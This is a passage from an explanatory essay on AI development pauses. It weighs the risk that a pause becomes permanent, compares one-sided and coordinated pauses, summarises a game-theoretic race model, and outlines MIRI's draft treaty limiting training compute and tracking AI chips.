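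On the person-affecting view, the best pause in Bostrom's plain model lasts only eight months and adds less than a year to average life expectancy. A permanent halt would reduce life expectancy by more than a thousand years, so a chance of about one in 1,300 that the pause becomes permanent would cancel the gain. With today's death rate, the best pause lasts 11 years, and the chance that would cancel the gain rises to about 8%.

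The timing of the risk that a pause becomes permanent also matters. If that risk builds up year by year, as people get used to the ban, it works like another risk of catastrophe and belongs in Binder's *h*. A chance of 0.64% a year adds up to 17% over 29 years, enough to make the full pause pointless. But a pause of about 11 years would still raise the chance of a good future from 80% to 86%. Launching at once is best only if the yearly chance of permanence exceeds about 2.5%.

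If the danger comes from stopping at all, as wolajacy's argument about investors suggests, shortening the pause does not help. A one-year pause breaks even at a 2.3% chance of becoming permanent, a five-year pause at 9% and a ten-year pause at 13%. People who fear a collapse in investment therefore have more reason to oppose a short legal pause than people who fear a pause gradually becoming politically entrenched.

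Barnett's estimate is hard to compare with these limits. He put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%, but by that he meant legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed end date, which might still end after 29 years. He was also estimating the chance that society would impose such restrictions at all, not the chance that a planned pause would turn into them.

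### Stopping alone or together

In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander complained in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* that public debate had mostly not got past the false claim that a pause must be one-sided. He accepted that there are good objections to pausing but said people seldom reached them. The claim matters because a one-sided pause is the easiest kind to dismiss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

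In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says his first choice is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the leading companies that take safety seriously to stop together at the last moment, when they have the most capable AI to help with safety research, and for as long as their joint lead over the others allows. He opposes the view that a company must stop and raise awareness whatever its rivals do, because that would give up the lead the second plan depends on.

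Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replied that the better version of a unilateral pause is conditional. One company stops training more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and resumes if its rivals do not follow. The company can start without waiting for an agreed definition of a pause. Lifland proposes something similar for the United States. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

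A conditional pause limits both how much of its lead a company loses and the risk that the pause becomes permanent, because it sets conditions for resuming. OpenAI's two pauses, one lasting two weeks and the other 11 days, show that a company can stop and start again. But these conditions also weaken the pause. A rival that expects the leader to resume within months has little reason to join, and a company losing customers has a strong incentive to conclude early that nobody will follow. Irving concedes that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence about what others intend.

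### When stopping serves a state's own interest

Critics often say that even if every state would be better off under a moratorium, each would gain by breaking it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a model of two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of superintelligence and both states suffer. A pausing state avoids this danger if it wins, but it is less likely to beat a rival that races.

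In the model, winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so at *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe is worth −*C*, and *C* can be greater than 1, so losing control can be far worse than losing the race. The stronger state is more likely to win, but the outcome is less predictable when nobody knows what building superintelligence will take.

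The table applies the paper's formulas to two equally strong states. It gives the value of *C* above which pausing is in a state's own interest.

| Conditions | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, fairly predictable race | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, less predictable race | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30%, fairly predictable race | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause, so inspections and diplomacy can help. The critics are therefore right only if leaders think losing control would not be much worse than losing the race.

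A one-sided pause can also make sense for a state that is well ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it should pause whatever its rival does once *C* exceeds about 1.4. The rival will also pause only if *C* exceeds about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival races, which is the outcome critics of one-sided pauses fear.

The model makes pausing look easier than it is. When both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely, and neither loses anything by waiting. A "pause" here means slow, careful development, so the model cannot show whether states would accept a halt that lasts for decades or never ends. It also assumes that the speed a state gains by racing is proportional to the safety it gives up. As a result, raising the risk from 15% to 20% makes a state less willing to pause against a racing rival,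 and the 8.9 in the first row becomes 11.8.

Roussel and colleagues think the conditions for a moratorium are limited but improving, because experts, voters and governments have become more worried since 2023. Their evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government considers losing control of AI several times worse than losing to its main rival.

### A draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, have proposed a treaty meant to supply the missing trust. The United States and China would lead a coalition, sit on its executive council and be free to check each other's compliance independently. The agreement would last, potentially for decades, until developers could build superintelligence safely. People could keep using existing AI in the meantime.

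The agreement limits the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could not use more than 10^24, would need approval and monitoring above 10^22, and could train smaller models freely. The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many operations. Anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, so the agreement could prevent larger successors but could not recall the copies already in circulation.

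Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, intelligence work, electricity use and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would reach the 10^22 limit in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach 10^24. A small secret group would therefore find it hard to break the upper limit, though not the lower one.

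Algorithms are again the weak point. If they kept improving at the rate Barnett cites, then after five years developers could use 10^24 operations to do what takes about 10^26 today. The agreement would therefore ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, and enforce the ban through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt their projects if necessary.

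Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would give up benefits, end the United States' lead, hurt financial markets and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current course creates more of that risk. They say the political will for the agreement does not yet exist. They estimate that a treaty without worldwide enforcement would hold for only a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

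The agreement has no fixed end date, so its chance of becoming permanent depends on how the coalition would decide that superintelligence is safe. Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or stopping development, from "green-lighting", or approving the next step. He expects green-lighting to be harder, because inspectors from rival countries might need to see one another's algorithms to judge whether a system is safe. Governments could agree to stop first and settle the approval process later, but they would then have to negotiate the end of the ban with rivals who might gain from keeping it.
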